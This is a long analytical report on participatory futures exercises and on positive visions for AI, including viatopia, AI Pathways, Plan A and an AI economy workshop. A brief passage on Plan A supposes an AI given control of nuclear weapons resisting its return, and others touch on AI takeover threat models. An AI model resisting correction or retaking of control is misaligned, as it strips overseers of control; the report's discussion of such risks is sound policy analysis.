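Even a well-timed exercise with a committed ministry can produce a vision that misrepresents what people want or what is possible. Organisers choose the participants and the material they work with. Participants avoid some subjects, often without noticing. Officials then choose which results to include when they write the plan.

### Who comes and who gets heard

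Organisers tend to invite people they already know, people with relevant jobs and people who can spare a working day, which favours officials and researchers. *The Anticipatory Governance of Sustainable Futures* (Muiderman, 2022) describes this problem in Bangladesh, where people involved in climate planning said that participatory exercises were often less inclusive than intended. They said the "usual suspects" came, while local communities, women's groups and young people were missing.

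Who attends the workshop affects what the vision contains. Reinhardt, Liersch and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic evaluation of scenario assessments supporting sustainable integrated natural resources management*, compared four African projects and noticed that people with environmental backgrounds were overrepresented in the workshops. They think including more social scientists and other groups would have made the results more useful. If the participants were all hydrologists, they would probably treat a water shortage as a matter of pumps and reservoirs. Adding a land lawyer might lead the group to discuss who owns the wells.

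Some organisers have deliberately invited a wider range of people, as in Honduras, where farmers criticised the draft strategy. According to Muiderman, Guatemala's agriculture ministry goes further and rejects studies of the future if the researchers did not work in a participatory way or involve the government early. This gives researchers a good reason to invite more people, though a ministry can't tell from a list of names whether anybody listened to them. There are also practical barriers, such as language in multicultural groups and access to technology in online workshops, which Hamann and colleagues mention in their guide for practitioners.

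Workshop participants may have very unequal influence. A farmer may hesitate to contradict the official who issues his irrigation permit, and a confident speaker can fill a group's flip chart before others have finished thinking. Hamann and colleagues say the facilitator should manage these power dynamics, and recommend someone with experience of group work and a basic understanding of the place. Organisers can also ask people to write down ideas alone and anonymously, so that the group judges each idea before learning whose it is.

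Neither remedy helps much if somebody powerful has set the terms beforehand, because participants may then have little effect on the vision, however long they discuss it. The Mekong River Commission, for example, developed nine climate scenarios for its 2016–2020 strategy and then held a two-year participatory process about their effects. Stakeholders could discuss the future only within those scenarios. Muiderman (2022) found something similar in *Approaches to anticipatory governance in West Africa*. Many exercises in the region were participatory, but stakeholders often received expert knowledge or discussed ways to adapt, rather than discussing which futures to consider and whose.

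### Agreement that leaves out the costs

At the end of a workshop, each group usually has to present one vision. The quickest way to agree is to keep the goals nobody objects to and leave out who pays for them. The Willamette restoration board, for example, did not rank its actions. A ranking would have shown which members would be disappointed.

Disagreement can also disappear later, when somebody writes up the results. The organisers of scenarios for India's 12th Five Year Plan wanted to include the views of all regions and social groups. According to Muiderman's thesis, the process ended in two macroeconomic scenarios that fitted existing policy. Across the cases in the thesis, ideas that clashed with the rest typically did not make it into policy.

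Muiderman takes a remedy from the work of Stirling, who studies how societies assess technology. Advisers should report disagreements openly and explain which course of action would be better under which assumptions and values. A report to Oregon's legislature might have listed what to fund first if farmland matters most, and what to fund first if salmon do. Such a report is less convenient than a unanimous recommendation but more useful to someone who has to choose. A facilitator can also bring out the conflicts earlier by giving the group an imaginary budget that covers only half of what it wants.

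### Futures people would rather not discuss

One of the projects Reinhardt and colleagues compared was in the Oum Zessar watershed in southern Tunisia, where farms, towns and other users compete for scarce groundwater. Regional experts wrote four scenarios running to 2050. They treated the aftermath of the 2010–11 revolution as one of the two most important uncertainties, since the political transition could be short or long. The team was reluctant to develop unpleasant scenarios. Reinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the country's long period of instability.

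People who worry about their jobs and safety may not want to spend a workshop imagining something worse, and in a tense political climate they may not feel safe doing so. The evidence for this reluctance in Tunisia is only the researchers' own observation, although they cite two earlier studies that noted the same reluctance. The participants did not avoid negative futures entirely, since one of the four Tunisian scenarios is called "Conflict-torn market orientation". Participants in another of the four projects, in the Rwenzori region of Uganda, were less restrained, and their scenarios include "Autocratic dangerous" and "Worst case".

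Reluctance to imagine unpleasant scenarios weakens a positive vision because the group needs those scenarios to test it. For example, a group might want farmers to share groundwater under rules that a local authority enforces. If nobody will imagine the authority collapsing, the group will not find out whether farmers could enforce the rules themselves.

Organisers can make bad events easier to discuss by introducing them, so that participants don't have to. The Ugandan team, for example, worked out how earthquakes and floods would affect its existing scenarios, though an earthquake is easier to talk about than a coup. Reinhardt and colleagues see scenario work's ability to reveal such biases as a benefit. They also cite research suggesting that scenario work reduces these biases, but say this needs further study.

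### Familiar ideas and unchecked ones

People imagine the future from what they already know, so, left to themselves, they often describe the present with small improvements, such as cleaner buses. The seeds method moves them further from the present, but they can still end up with clichés. The groups in Cape Town and Stockholm that used it arrived at rather similar worlds of green cities, sharing and local democracy.

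Few organisers check the results thoroughly. According to *Scenario planning for climate adaptation and management*, about half of the 42 mountain projects reviewed by Thorn and colleagues tested their scenarios for either plausibility or consistency, and very few tested for both. A scenario is plausible if it could happen, and consistent if its parts could happen together. Cheap water for every farm and a recovering aquifer are each plausible, but a vision that promises both in the same dry valley is probably inconsistent.

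The Tunisian team did more checking than most. It concluded that the rapid economic growth in one scenario could not last until 2050, because dependence on exports would expose the country to shocks, inequality would cause unrest, water was limited, and the public would not tolerate so much environmental damage. The team therefore rewrote the story so that it changed direction partway through. When the team put the scenario into a water model, groundwater ran out quickly in the first results because the scenario assumed unrealistic growth in demand, especially for irrigation.

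All this work did not fully convince the local researchers, who still saw a lack of plausibility and consistency when surveyed about a year after the project ended. The Tunisian project was the only one of the four to meet all of Reinhardt and colleagues' criteria, but local researchers in Uganda and Mali rated their simpler projects more highly. These ratings are weak evidence because each team of two to four people gave only one survey response. Still, a long and complicated process can make the results hard for anyone else to follow. It may be better to do a few quick checks, such as comparing the vision with past rates of change or asking an outside expert to add up the water, land and money it requires.

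### How probable futures push out the others

In *Is anticipatory governance opening up or closing down future possibilities?* (2023), Muiderman, Vervoort and colleagues studied how options disappear between an exercise and a climate policy. They worked in West Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Central America. According to the version in Muiderman's thesis, they covered 21 countries: five with low GDP in each region, plus Costa Rica as a contrast.

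They first collected policies, reports and academic papers to see which methods governments used. Then they examined 12 processes in detail, three per region, and interviewed 41 people who had run them, connected them to policy or written the policies. They discussed the findings in six focus groups of 10 to 20 people. They classified the processes by four approaches to the future, which the table illustrates with questions about an imaginary coast.

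| Approach | Purpose | Question about the coast |
|---|---|---|
| Probable futures | Reduce risk through planning | How far will the sea probably rise, and how high should the embankment be? |
| Plausible futures | Prepare for several developments | Would the plan still work if the sea rose faster and farm exports collapsed? |
| Plural futures | Help different people create alternatives | How do fishers, farmers and townspeople want to live here? |
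| Critical study of futures | Expose the political effects of images of the future | Who gains if officials describe a village as doomed? |

Most processes mixed these approaches. Probable futures were the most common, followed by plausible ones. Few processes imagined plural futures or examined their political effects, and those that did were mainly in Central America. The main finding is that many exercises prompted discussion of deep uncertainty and different worldviews but mostly informed technocratic, step-by-step plans.

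For the Bangladesh Delta Plan 2100, for example, Dutch consultants wrote four scenarios to test the plan against. A government economic division then brought in a second team, which proposed to check and extend the scenarios with models. The first team objected because it had never meant the scenarios to be forecasts. The second team turned two of the four into economic policy scenarios that were easier to explain to policymakers, and the original set ended up in an annex.

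In Burkina Faso, CCAFS used several plausible scenarios to help revise a rural development plan. Policymakers valued the help, but mainly as technical assistance in reducing risk. The published plan shows two quantitative scenarios from a separate process run by the UN's food agency and does not explain what the participants contributed. One interviewee said that crediting the scenario process would not be "the right jargon" for a policy document. Another interviewee in the region saw participatory scenarios as what you use "because you don't have anything else", meaning that you lack the capacity to run a simulation.

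Probable futures have an advantage because they look like the evidence that ministries use to justify spending. But once planners settle on a likely sea level and a flood risk to reduce, they have little reason to consider options that make sense only in a different society, such as moving a town inland or giving fishing communities control of the coast. In Utrecht University's *Closing down futures in the world's most vulnerable regions?*, Vervoort adds that the people who do these analyses usually hold power already, so their methods tend to leave out radically different futures and the views of vulnerable groups.

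Costa Rica's process was more open. The government ran thousands of scenarios through models, then held participatory workshops to imagine deeper emission cuts than the models had shown. One exercise in 2020 involved 350 people, and the government committed to repeating the dialogue every five years. But officials had wanted deeper cuts from the start, so their ambition may explain the openness better than the workshops do.

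The study is good evidence that narrowing is common, but weaker evidence of how common, because the researchers chose the 12 processes for variety and relied on interpretation to classify them. The Bangladeshi and Burkinabè cases show where narrowing happens. Four of the researchers worked for CCAFS, which took part in at least four of the 12 processes.

They also treat openness as desirable without measuring whether more open processes led to better results. The Vietnamese government's sea-level scenarios were the most closed of the cases, and they became the baseline for all of the country's climate decisions. Anyone who wants a usable vision has to narrow the options at some point. In Bangladesh, planners dropped some scenarios, but the bigger problem was that they changed what the scenarios were for.

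### Whose idea of planning?

Funders usually want a project to have a target date, a list of measures and indicators of progress. This assumes that people can divide the future into periods and manage it, which not everybody believes. The Michigan synthesis summarises an Arctic review by Flynn and colleagues, which found that time and uncertainty had different meanings in Western and Arctic Indigenous cultures. Inuit and Western ideas about planning also differed, and some Indigenous people had reservations about discussing possible future events at all. A facilitator who asks for a vision of 2050 may therefore impose a way of thinking about the future before the discussion starts.

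*The future as a public good*, which focuses particularly on Africa, broadens this criticism. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Imagining the future meets both conditions. But experts can turn it into something more like a private club by setting entry requirements and inventing specialised tools, or into a private good by charging for their services. One example is a 1994 vision for West Africa in 2020, which the OECD and the Club du Sahel prepared with Western experts in the lead.

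The paper names Futures Wheels and Three Horizons charts among the tools that keep outsiders away. The Cape Town participants used both within three days, so the barrier can be overcome, although they needed a facilitator. The paper's remedy is participatory action research, in which local people help produce the knowledge instead of receiving it from experts. This proposal is conceptual and has no field evidence behind it.

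Foreign funding may make the problem worse. In the South Asian cases, foreign consortia funded, designed and ran all but one of the processes, and Muiderman blames this for their technocratic focus on risk. But foreign funding doesn't explain everything. Bangladesh's own government mainly funds computer models of floods, so a technical focus can also come from within a country. Vietnam's government directly controlled a very closed process, while Costa Rica's open one involved CCAFS, an international programme.

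A workshop can do harm beyond producing a poor vision. Muiderman mentions that in Cambodia, information from a futures project helped someone grab land from smallholders. A map of where farming will thrive is useful to farmers, but also to investors who want their land. Organisers should therefore agree with participants beforehand on who may see and use the results.

### When a language model writes the scenarios

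In many exercises, participants supply ideas and experts write the scenarios afterwards, so the participants don't see how their notes became a story. Generative AI can produce a draft during the workshop. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tried this with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden, who were planning the city's future recycling system.

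The managers worked in two groups. Each group first discussed a scenario that the researchers had already generated, then made a new one by choosing one option from each of seven themes. For instance, products could become simpler or more complex, and energy could be abundant, uncertain or scarce. A facilitator entered the choices into ChatGPT 3.5 and refined the drafts with further prompts while the managers listened to a presentation. Afterwards the groups discussed what each scenario would mean for the company, and the facilitators used their comments in a roadmap.

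The main gain was speed, which let the managers question the drafts on the same day, while they still remembered why they had made their choices. Persson and colleagues did not compare the time or quality with those of an ordinary workshop.

Six of the ten managers answered a survey in the following weeks. When asked whether creating a scenario had given them a feeling of ownership, five chose 4 out of 5 and one chose 3. On average, they rated ChatGPT's contribution 4.33 and the clarity of the method 3.50. So they did not seem to feel that ChatGPT had taken the scenarios away from them. But without a comparison group, we can't tell whether ChatGPT increased their sense of ownership. They might have felt just as much ownership if they had chosen the trends and argued about the results with a human writer, and more if they had written the stories themselves.

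Persson and colleagues acknowledge that they replaced one black box with another. Producers and private companies manage most of the waste in both "Tough match" and "The circular evolution", which was generated in advance. In the first scenario, they are blamed for poor coordination. In the second, they treat waste as a valuable resource and design products that are easier to recycle. Both results came from ChatGPT, perhaps with help from the follow-up prompts, because the choice of who manages the waste implied neither. The prompts also include assumptions about the supply of raw materials that are not among the seven published themes, so it is unclear who chose those assumptions.

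A questionable draft can still be useful. In one scenario, ChatGPT presented a trend as positive, but some managers considered it negative, and this started a discussion. People may find it easier to criticise a machine's assumptions than a colleague's.

Persson and colleagues also worry that language models recombine existing material and could make people's ideas of the future more alike. ChatGPT 3.5 is now several generations old, so its rather bland scenarios are weak evidence of how original a current model could be. The themes also limited the scenarios, since none covered how much people would buy in the first place. But if hundreds of workshops use the same few models, their visions could converge even if each one is well written. Participants could guard against this by writing the prompts themselves, asking for several conflicting drafts and marking every claim that did not come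 from the group.

### Should a vision be radical or plausible?

Several of these remedies conflict with each other. Plausibility checks remove fantasies, but they can also remove the large changes that made a vision worth having.

People judge what is plausible by what they have seen, so they are likely to underrate changes that have no precedent. In the Willamette basin, a judgement of this kind kept major changes to water rights off the maps. Fredström, Pereira and colleagues (2023) begin *Deconstructing the myths and stories we tell ourselves about the future* with the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin's remark that the power of capitalism seems inescapable, but so did the divine right of kings. They note that researchers increasingly call for radical transformation of society to avoid catastrophic climate change and create a fairer future.

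On the other hand, officials cannot act on an impossible vision, and it may discredit the sensible proposals alongside it. People who have to give something up for a vision also deserve some evidence that it can work. Radical stories make it easy to skip the difficult part, as the Cape Town group did with its benevolent superintelligence.

In an exercise by ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries, participants described the future they wanted for farming under climate change. Member countries at first thought the visions impossibly optimistic and naive, but the resulting roadmap later became the basis of a joint statement by all the members on resilient agriculture. The first judgement was therefore too harsh. However, the governments took up a roadmap with a timeline and priorities rather than the visions themselves, and a joint statement commits them to much less than a budget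 would.

Much of the dispute arises because people use "implausible" for different kinds of obstacle. Tunisia's groundwater sets a physical limit, and a vision that ignores it is wrong. Oregon's water rights are laws, which a legislature can change with enough public support. A group should reject visions that break physical limits, but treat legal and political obstacles as problems to address in the pathway. In the Willamette basin, scientists could have drawn a fourth map that assumed new water laws and labelled it as such. Residents could then have seen how much water the rivers would gain and decided whether that was worth a long political fight.

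## What do existing positive visions for AI say, and what do they leave out?

Several prominent writers on AI say that hardly anyone has a positive vision for it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, the philosopher William MacAskill discussed companies' plans to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as good as humans. He said "we're careening towards this vision that is just a void" and admitted that he had no idea what a good society containing trillions of AIs would look like. An organiser of an expert workshop wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that the best plan still seemed to be to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold.

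In *Positive visions for AI* (2024), Rudolf Laine and Florence Hinder argue that hopes for AI shrank as the technology came closer. Some people expected extinction and focused on preventing it. Others worked on policy and didn't want to sound like science fiction, and many researchers turned to concrete problems in machine learning.

Philosophers, novelists and executives have all described attractive futures with AI, so the complaint that positive visions are lacking is somewhat exaggerated. It is much harder to find an account of how a whole society would work in such a future and how people would get there.

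### Viatopia: a good position without a chosen destination

MacAskill's own proposal is "viatopia", a word he coined to mean "by way of this place". *Viatopia*, an essay he published through the research organisation Forethought in January 2026, uses it for a society that is not yet ideal but is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody knows yet what that future would look like. MacAskill thinks humanity can prepare for superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at everything) much as a teenager can see that a good education will help before she knows what career she wants.

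MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians work out an ideal society and aim for it. He objects that every generation has had people who were sure what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found the result appalling. The second approach, Karl Popper's "piecemeal engineering", is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill has more sympathy for this, but he expects many huge problems to arrive at once, so people will need some way to decide which to solve first.

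MacAskill describes what a viatopia might contain by borrowing the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The equivalents for a society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help people choose well, such as keeping many futures possible and organising debates so that better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional.

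A note in the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives a stricter definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome", meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that outcome is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, a viatopia must score at least 50. A society with a 99% chance of a comfortable but limited future worth 30 and a 1% chance of extinction scores 29.7, so it fails despite its low risk of extinction. A society with a 60% chance of a future worth 90 and a 40% chance of extinction scores 54 and qualifies.

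That second result is odd because MacAskill's list includes a very low risk of catastrophe. For people who don't think value can be measured on such a scale, he offers an alternative that requires a very high chance of a near-best outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. This alternative would suit most people better than the calculation.

A larger difficulty is that MacAskill's list includes both abundance and safety, but his essay doesn't say how much of one to give up for the other. He criticises the piecemeal approach for a similar reason, that it gives no way to decide whether to speed AI up and cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* is more concrete. Its priorities include preventing dictatorship after AGI, improving the governance of projects to build superintelligence,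 and developing rights for AIs. A funder could use that list, although much of it might also have come from the piecemeal approach.

### Five kinds of vision

The broadest overview is *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Its author was mentored by Rose Hadshar, received comments from 15 other people, and used Claude Opus 4.7 for some help with drafting. The survey sorts the visions into five overlapping clusters.

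| Cluster | Central idea | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance aligns incentives | AI makes people so rich, and bargaining so cheap, that fighting over shares stops being worthwhile | What prevents a last scramble for power before the wealth arrives? |
| Liberal pluralism | Communities follow different ideals, and anyone can leave | Who enforces the right to leave against a superintelligence? |
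| Waypoint futures, including viatopia | Humanity keeps its options open until it knows more | Who decides that the period of reflection is over? |
| Cosmic bargains | Humans accept a limited part of the universe, and AIs take the rest | Why would a far more powerful AI make the deal, or keep it? |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought better | How could anyone check the answer, and whose preferences count? |

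People can combine these visions. For instance, abundance could give each community in a pluralist world the resources to live as it likes. Other visions fit less neatly, such as the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to end suffering by re-engineering its biological causes.

The survey also separates visions that name a destination from those that name a "generator", a process for producing good outcomes. A cosmic bargain is a destination because it fixes who gets what, while liberal pluralism is a process because it sets rules for living together without saying how people will live. A process leaves room to correct mistakes, but somebody has to protect it. A rule that everyone must always be free to leave a community, for example, has to be permanent or nearly so. The survey suggests making such rules hard but not impossible to amend, like a constitution.

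Its most important criticism is that most visions describe a stable end state and leave out the transition to it. During the transition, AI will be taking over AI research, institutions for cooperation won't be ready, and it won't be settled who holds power. A government that expects enormous wealth in ten years has good reason to spend those years making sure it controls that wealth. Participants in the seeds workshops in Cape Town and Stockholm had similar trouble imagining how powerful people would lose their power.

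This criticism is one reader's judgement, and the survey doesn't count how many visions have an account of the transition. The author acknowledges that the survey's sources come almost entirely from AI safety, effective altruism, the rationalist community and analytic philosophy, and suggests looking at religious and non-Western thought next. The table above therefore shows what a fairly small group of people hopes for.

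Two of the survey's other observations would help anyone planning a workshop. The first is that people who seem to disagree about ideals often disagree about facts. Someone who thinks AI will make devastating attacks easy may accept concentrated power to stop them, while someone more worried about dictatorship will want power spread out. The second is that better tools for forecasting, negotiating and coordinating would help in nearly every cluster. That is useful, but about as general as the measures that worked in all four European water scenarios.

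### What company leaders promise

The most widely heard visions come from the people building AI. MacAskill's note lists the main ones. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written at greatest length, in "Machines of Loving Grace", and Sam Altman of OpenAI has written "Moore's Law for Everything" and "Planning for AGI and beyond". Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have mostly commented in interviews. Together they promise cures for disease, better mental health, excellent education and radical abundance.

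By 2026 the message was much the same. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* calls it the "cure cancer, solve energy" consensus and accepts that these things are well worth having. But an AI that can cure cancer can do many other things, and someone will use it to do them. Abundance also can't give everyone the things people value because others don't have them. If all incomes rise tenfold, the house with the best view still goes to the highest bidder. Even with abundance, someone has to decide who controls the AI.

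The criticism is a little too sweeping. In his 2021 essay, Altman proposes taxing large companies and land and sharing the proceeds among all adult citizens. In his 2024 essay, Amodei discusses democracy and how people might find meaning when AI does most of the work. But both discuss the hardest questions only briefly, and their companies gain if the public looks forward to the future they describe.

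Fiction may have had as much influence as any essay. According to the survey, AI company leaders often mention Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent superintelligent machines look after a society without scarcity. The machines in these stories are already trustworthy, as is the kind superintelligence imagined by the Cape Town group.

### AI Pathways: two futures for 2035

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, tried to be more concrete with AI Pathways, two scenarios published in August 2025 that run to 2035. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both, drawing on expert interviews and several rounds of written feedback. The institute lists 13 contributors for each scenario, including the economist Anton Korinek for one and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, for the other. It says the contributors do not necessarily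 endorse the scenarios.

In the Tool AI scenario, developers build powerful systems that assist people but have little ability to act on their own. The idea is that such tools could deliver many of the benefits people expect from AGI with less danger. For example, a tool might suggest a thousand possible drugs, and human researchers would decide which to test.

The other scenario is called d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration. Here people speed up technologies that help them cooperate and protect themselves, and no central authority directs the work. Communities have their own solar panels and batteries, which earn them money from the grid in normal times and supply power when it fails. The report acknowledges that richer communities could afford much better protection than poorer ones.

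Each scenario in Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* has a timeline, enabling conditions and trade-offs. The institute offers the scenarios as starting points for critique and stress-testing, not as predictions or endorsements. It also worked with the forecasting site Metaculus on questions about key milestones, with $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. Few visions invite people to find mistakes in this way. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader pointed out that batteries are still far too expensive to store several days of power, and that farming under artificial light is very inefficient.

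According to the Tool AI report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least in the near term. The same reader contrasted this with an earlier poll they had run of forum users, in which only one of 39 voted to ban AI agents, systems that act on their own. A member of the project team replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as an interim step and might have reacted very differently to a permanent limit. Both results could therefore be right, and anyone who claims support for a vision of Tool AI needs to say how long the limit would last.

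The Tool AI scenario has also become harder to reach. Coding agents spread quickly in early 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) mentions, so the scenario would now require restricting products that people already use.

### Plan A: a vision that includes the transition

Plan A, published in July 2026, is the most detailed attempt to fill the gap that the survey identified. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

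The story runs year by year:

1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China agree to slow down together. They control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move them to licensed data centres, which each side can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable AIs under a limit that both countries raise together. The benefits spread, and a "citizen's dividend" replaces lost wages.
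3. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts. Inside secured data centres, these AIs work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend.
4. Around 2040, if people are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give them the final say over a few critical matters, such as nuclear weapons. Humans continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows.

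In their introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) list four principles behind the plan. Countries should buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread AI widely and keep the process reversible. Reversibility matters because chips keep accumulating during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would go faster than the old one. Under the plan, countries would therefore destroy the data centres they had built since signing.

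Change is still fast during the slowdown. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and countries limit their economies to doubling once a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote some of the text, the dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. That increase looks too large given the growth limit, which would let output only quadruple in two years, though the figures' adjustment for falling prices may explain some of the difference. Precise numbers make a vision easier to check without making it more likely to be right.

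The team gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse.

### Should anyone be writing positive visions?

If superintelligence is as dangerous as MacAskill and Kokotajlo believe, the obvious response is to delay it, and an attractive picture of life afterwards could make people less willing to do so. This worry is reasonable. Laine and Hinder, for example, point out that more than 50 million people a year die against their will, and they want medicine to be able to cure every cause of death as soon as possible. They also urge great caution about AI that improves itself, but a reader could easily remember only the part about cures.

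Wehner (2025), in *Envision paradise in the face of catastrophe*, replies that people need to think about the end goal to steer towards it. Plan A is a better answer, because it makes delay part of the vision and argues that people will still get cures in the 2030s. The objection therefore applies mainly to visions that list the benefits and skip the transition. Laine and Hinder make the opposite objection, that writing about catastrophe can help cause it. They note that Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, with getting him interested in AI. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

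Utopias also have a poor record, even leaving aside the atrocities people have committed in their name. MacAskill accepts this and offers viatopia in response. Viatopia avoids choosing an ideal society, which reduces the danger of choosing the wrong one but doesn't remove it. It also isn't neutral, because someone whose religious beliefs already settle how people should live may see no reason for humanity to keep the question open. The survey also identifies a paradox in the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Toby Ord for a safe, stable period in which humanity debates what a good future would be. Making the world safe enough may require irreversible decisions about global government and AI, which people were supposed to reflect on first.

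A further objection is that people agree much more readily on disasters than on ideals. The survey and a commenter on *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* both make this point without giving data, but it is probably true. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want humanity to continue in something like its present form with people who think a great future must be radically different, perhaps with other kinds of beings in it. Both groups want to avoid obvious catastrophes, but they could disagree profoundly about everything after that.

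Agreeing on which disasters to avoid doesn't settle much about what a good future would look like. Two governments can both prevent extinction and still differ completely on who owns the robots. Even the agreement is incomplete, because some writers would welcome AIs replacing humanity, which most people would call a disaster. The survey leaves these visions out because people dispute whether they are positive. It would make sense to treat the disasters that nearly everyone rejects as limits and develop several visions within them, much as the Nature Futures Framework keeps different ways of valuing nature separate.

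### Can anyone use viatopia or Plan A?

The table applies the six tests of a usable vision to viatopia, as MacAskill's January essay describes it, and to Plan A.

| Test | Viatopia | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks real options | Barely: it favours keeping options open, but not clearly speed or delay | Yes: a verified slowdown comes before faster progress |
| Has a pathway | No | Yes, year by year to 2040 |
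| Names who must act | No: it mostly refers to "we" and "society" | Yes: the US and Chinese governments, chip makers and AI companies |
| Survives a stress test | Partly: it is meant to suit many moral views, but the essay doesn't try it under different conditions | Partly: it allows for cheating and a collapse of the deal, but assumes wise American leaders |
| Affected people endorse it | Not shown | Not shown |
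| People can revise it | In principle, but nobody has the job of checking | Largely, until AIs take over critical decisions |

Suppose a US senator has to vote on a ban on new data centres. Under Viatopia, she would ask whether the ban keeps good futures possible, but supporters and opponents could each claim that their position does. Plan A proposes a specific alternative, letting companies build data centres that foreign inspectors can monitor. Astral Codex Ten recommends that voters use the plan as a minimum standard for judging what politicians offer.

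Plan A is weakest in its stress test. It takes Chinese cheating seriously, estimating that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But it stipulates that America makes only good choices. The Dutch Randstad planners made a similar mistake when they considered only futures with high economic growth. The Plan A team estimates at least an 80% chance that nothing like the plan will happen.

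The measures on Kokotajlo's shorter list for policymakers would still be useful in that case. They include tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on research, perhaps to 20%. The United States could adopt these measures without China, and Kokotajlo now thinks it should regulate at home first. A more robust vision could have them at its core and treat the treaty as contingent.

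The handover around 2040 is a problem if the plan later needs revising. The plan lets governments wait as long as they need before they trust an AI with nuclear weapons, but taking the weapons back afterwards may be very difficult, especially if the AI disagrees.

Wider participation could help most with endorsement. According to the forum thread *AI 2040*, Plan A has six authors. One reader in the thread doubted that something so far from ordinary politics would persuade policymakers. AI Pathways drew on 26 people, nearly all specialists in technology, science or economics. Warehouse workers, nurses and mayors could say whether they would accept a dividend in place of a job, and what else they would want in return. A workshop would suit this better than a poll, because people could ask whether a limit on AI is temporary before forming an opinion.

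New participants could also find assumptions that the authors missed. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies, since politicians would have strong reasons to do so and the law might allow it. Someone who had worked in a legislature might have raised this while the team was still drafting. People from religious communities, or from countries with no large AI companies, might question the goals as well as the steps for reaching them.

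Citizens in a workshop have to rely on experts for technical questions, such as whether inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips or whether ten years is long enough to solve alignment. A workshop also cannot make China sign a treaty. But if Kokotajlo is right that the best available plan carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, somebody has to decide whether the benefits justify that risk, and an AI forecaster has no more right to make that decision than anyone else.

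## What have participatory exercises on AI produced?

Several organisations have held workshops on futures with AI. Most participants were experts or leaders rather than, say, nurses or warehouse workers. The workshops produced scenarios, lists of proposals and a few positive visions, but their organisers report no resulting change to any law, budget or company policy. Some of the workshops are too recent to expect such changes yet. At least one exercise that only asked people what they prefer clearly affected an AI company's product, but it addressed a much narrower question.

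### When organisers write the futures

The workshop closest to current policy took place in Washington on 29 and 30 July 2026. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings AI companies together with civil society groups and academics, hosted it with the Windfall Trust, which helps governments prepare for AI's economic effects, according to CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown*. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* reports that the 46 participants came from leading AI companies, unions, civil society and international organisations. They were members of an existing steering committee and invited guests, and about a third had ties to industry.

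The organisers gave participants two scenarios for 2030, based partly on modelling by the OECD. In the "Slow" future, AI keeps improving but disruption is gradual, and people notice it as unstable earnings or fewer hours of work than they want. In the "Fast" future, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive*, written before the workshop, explains that scenarios let people discuss a concrete future instead of debating probabilities in the abstract.

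Small groups, some focused on the United States and others on the rest of the world, revised and added to a list of possible recommendations, then voted on the most promising ideas. Partnership on AI calls this working backwards to actions that make sense in 2026 whichever future arrives. Backcasting usually starts from a future people want, but neither of these futures was meant to be desirable. The exercise was closer to the crash-test in Honduras, except that it tested a list of proposals instead of a draft policy. The test was also fairly narrow, since the two futures differ mainly in speed. For example, a tax on AI profits might work at either speed but still fail if the profits moved abroad.

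The American groups favoured taxing wealth from AI, extending collective bargaining, reforming unemployment insurance, expanding training at community colleges and in apprenticeships, and providing public services that don't depend on having a job. The global groups favoured open AI models trained on local data, worker protections in public procurement, a say for workers in how employers use AI, and better data on how AI affects jobs.

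Unions and development agencies already wanted many of these things, but the scenarios seem to have affected the answer in two places. Participants proposed building on Medicare and Social Security because in the "Fast" future there might be no time to set up anything new. The Americans also generally gave training priority in both futures, while the global groups tended to see it as more relevant to the "Slow" one and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the "Fast" one. A government outside the United States therefore has some reason not to treat retraining as a safe choice.

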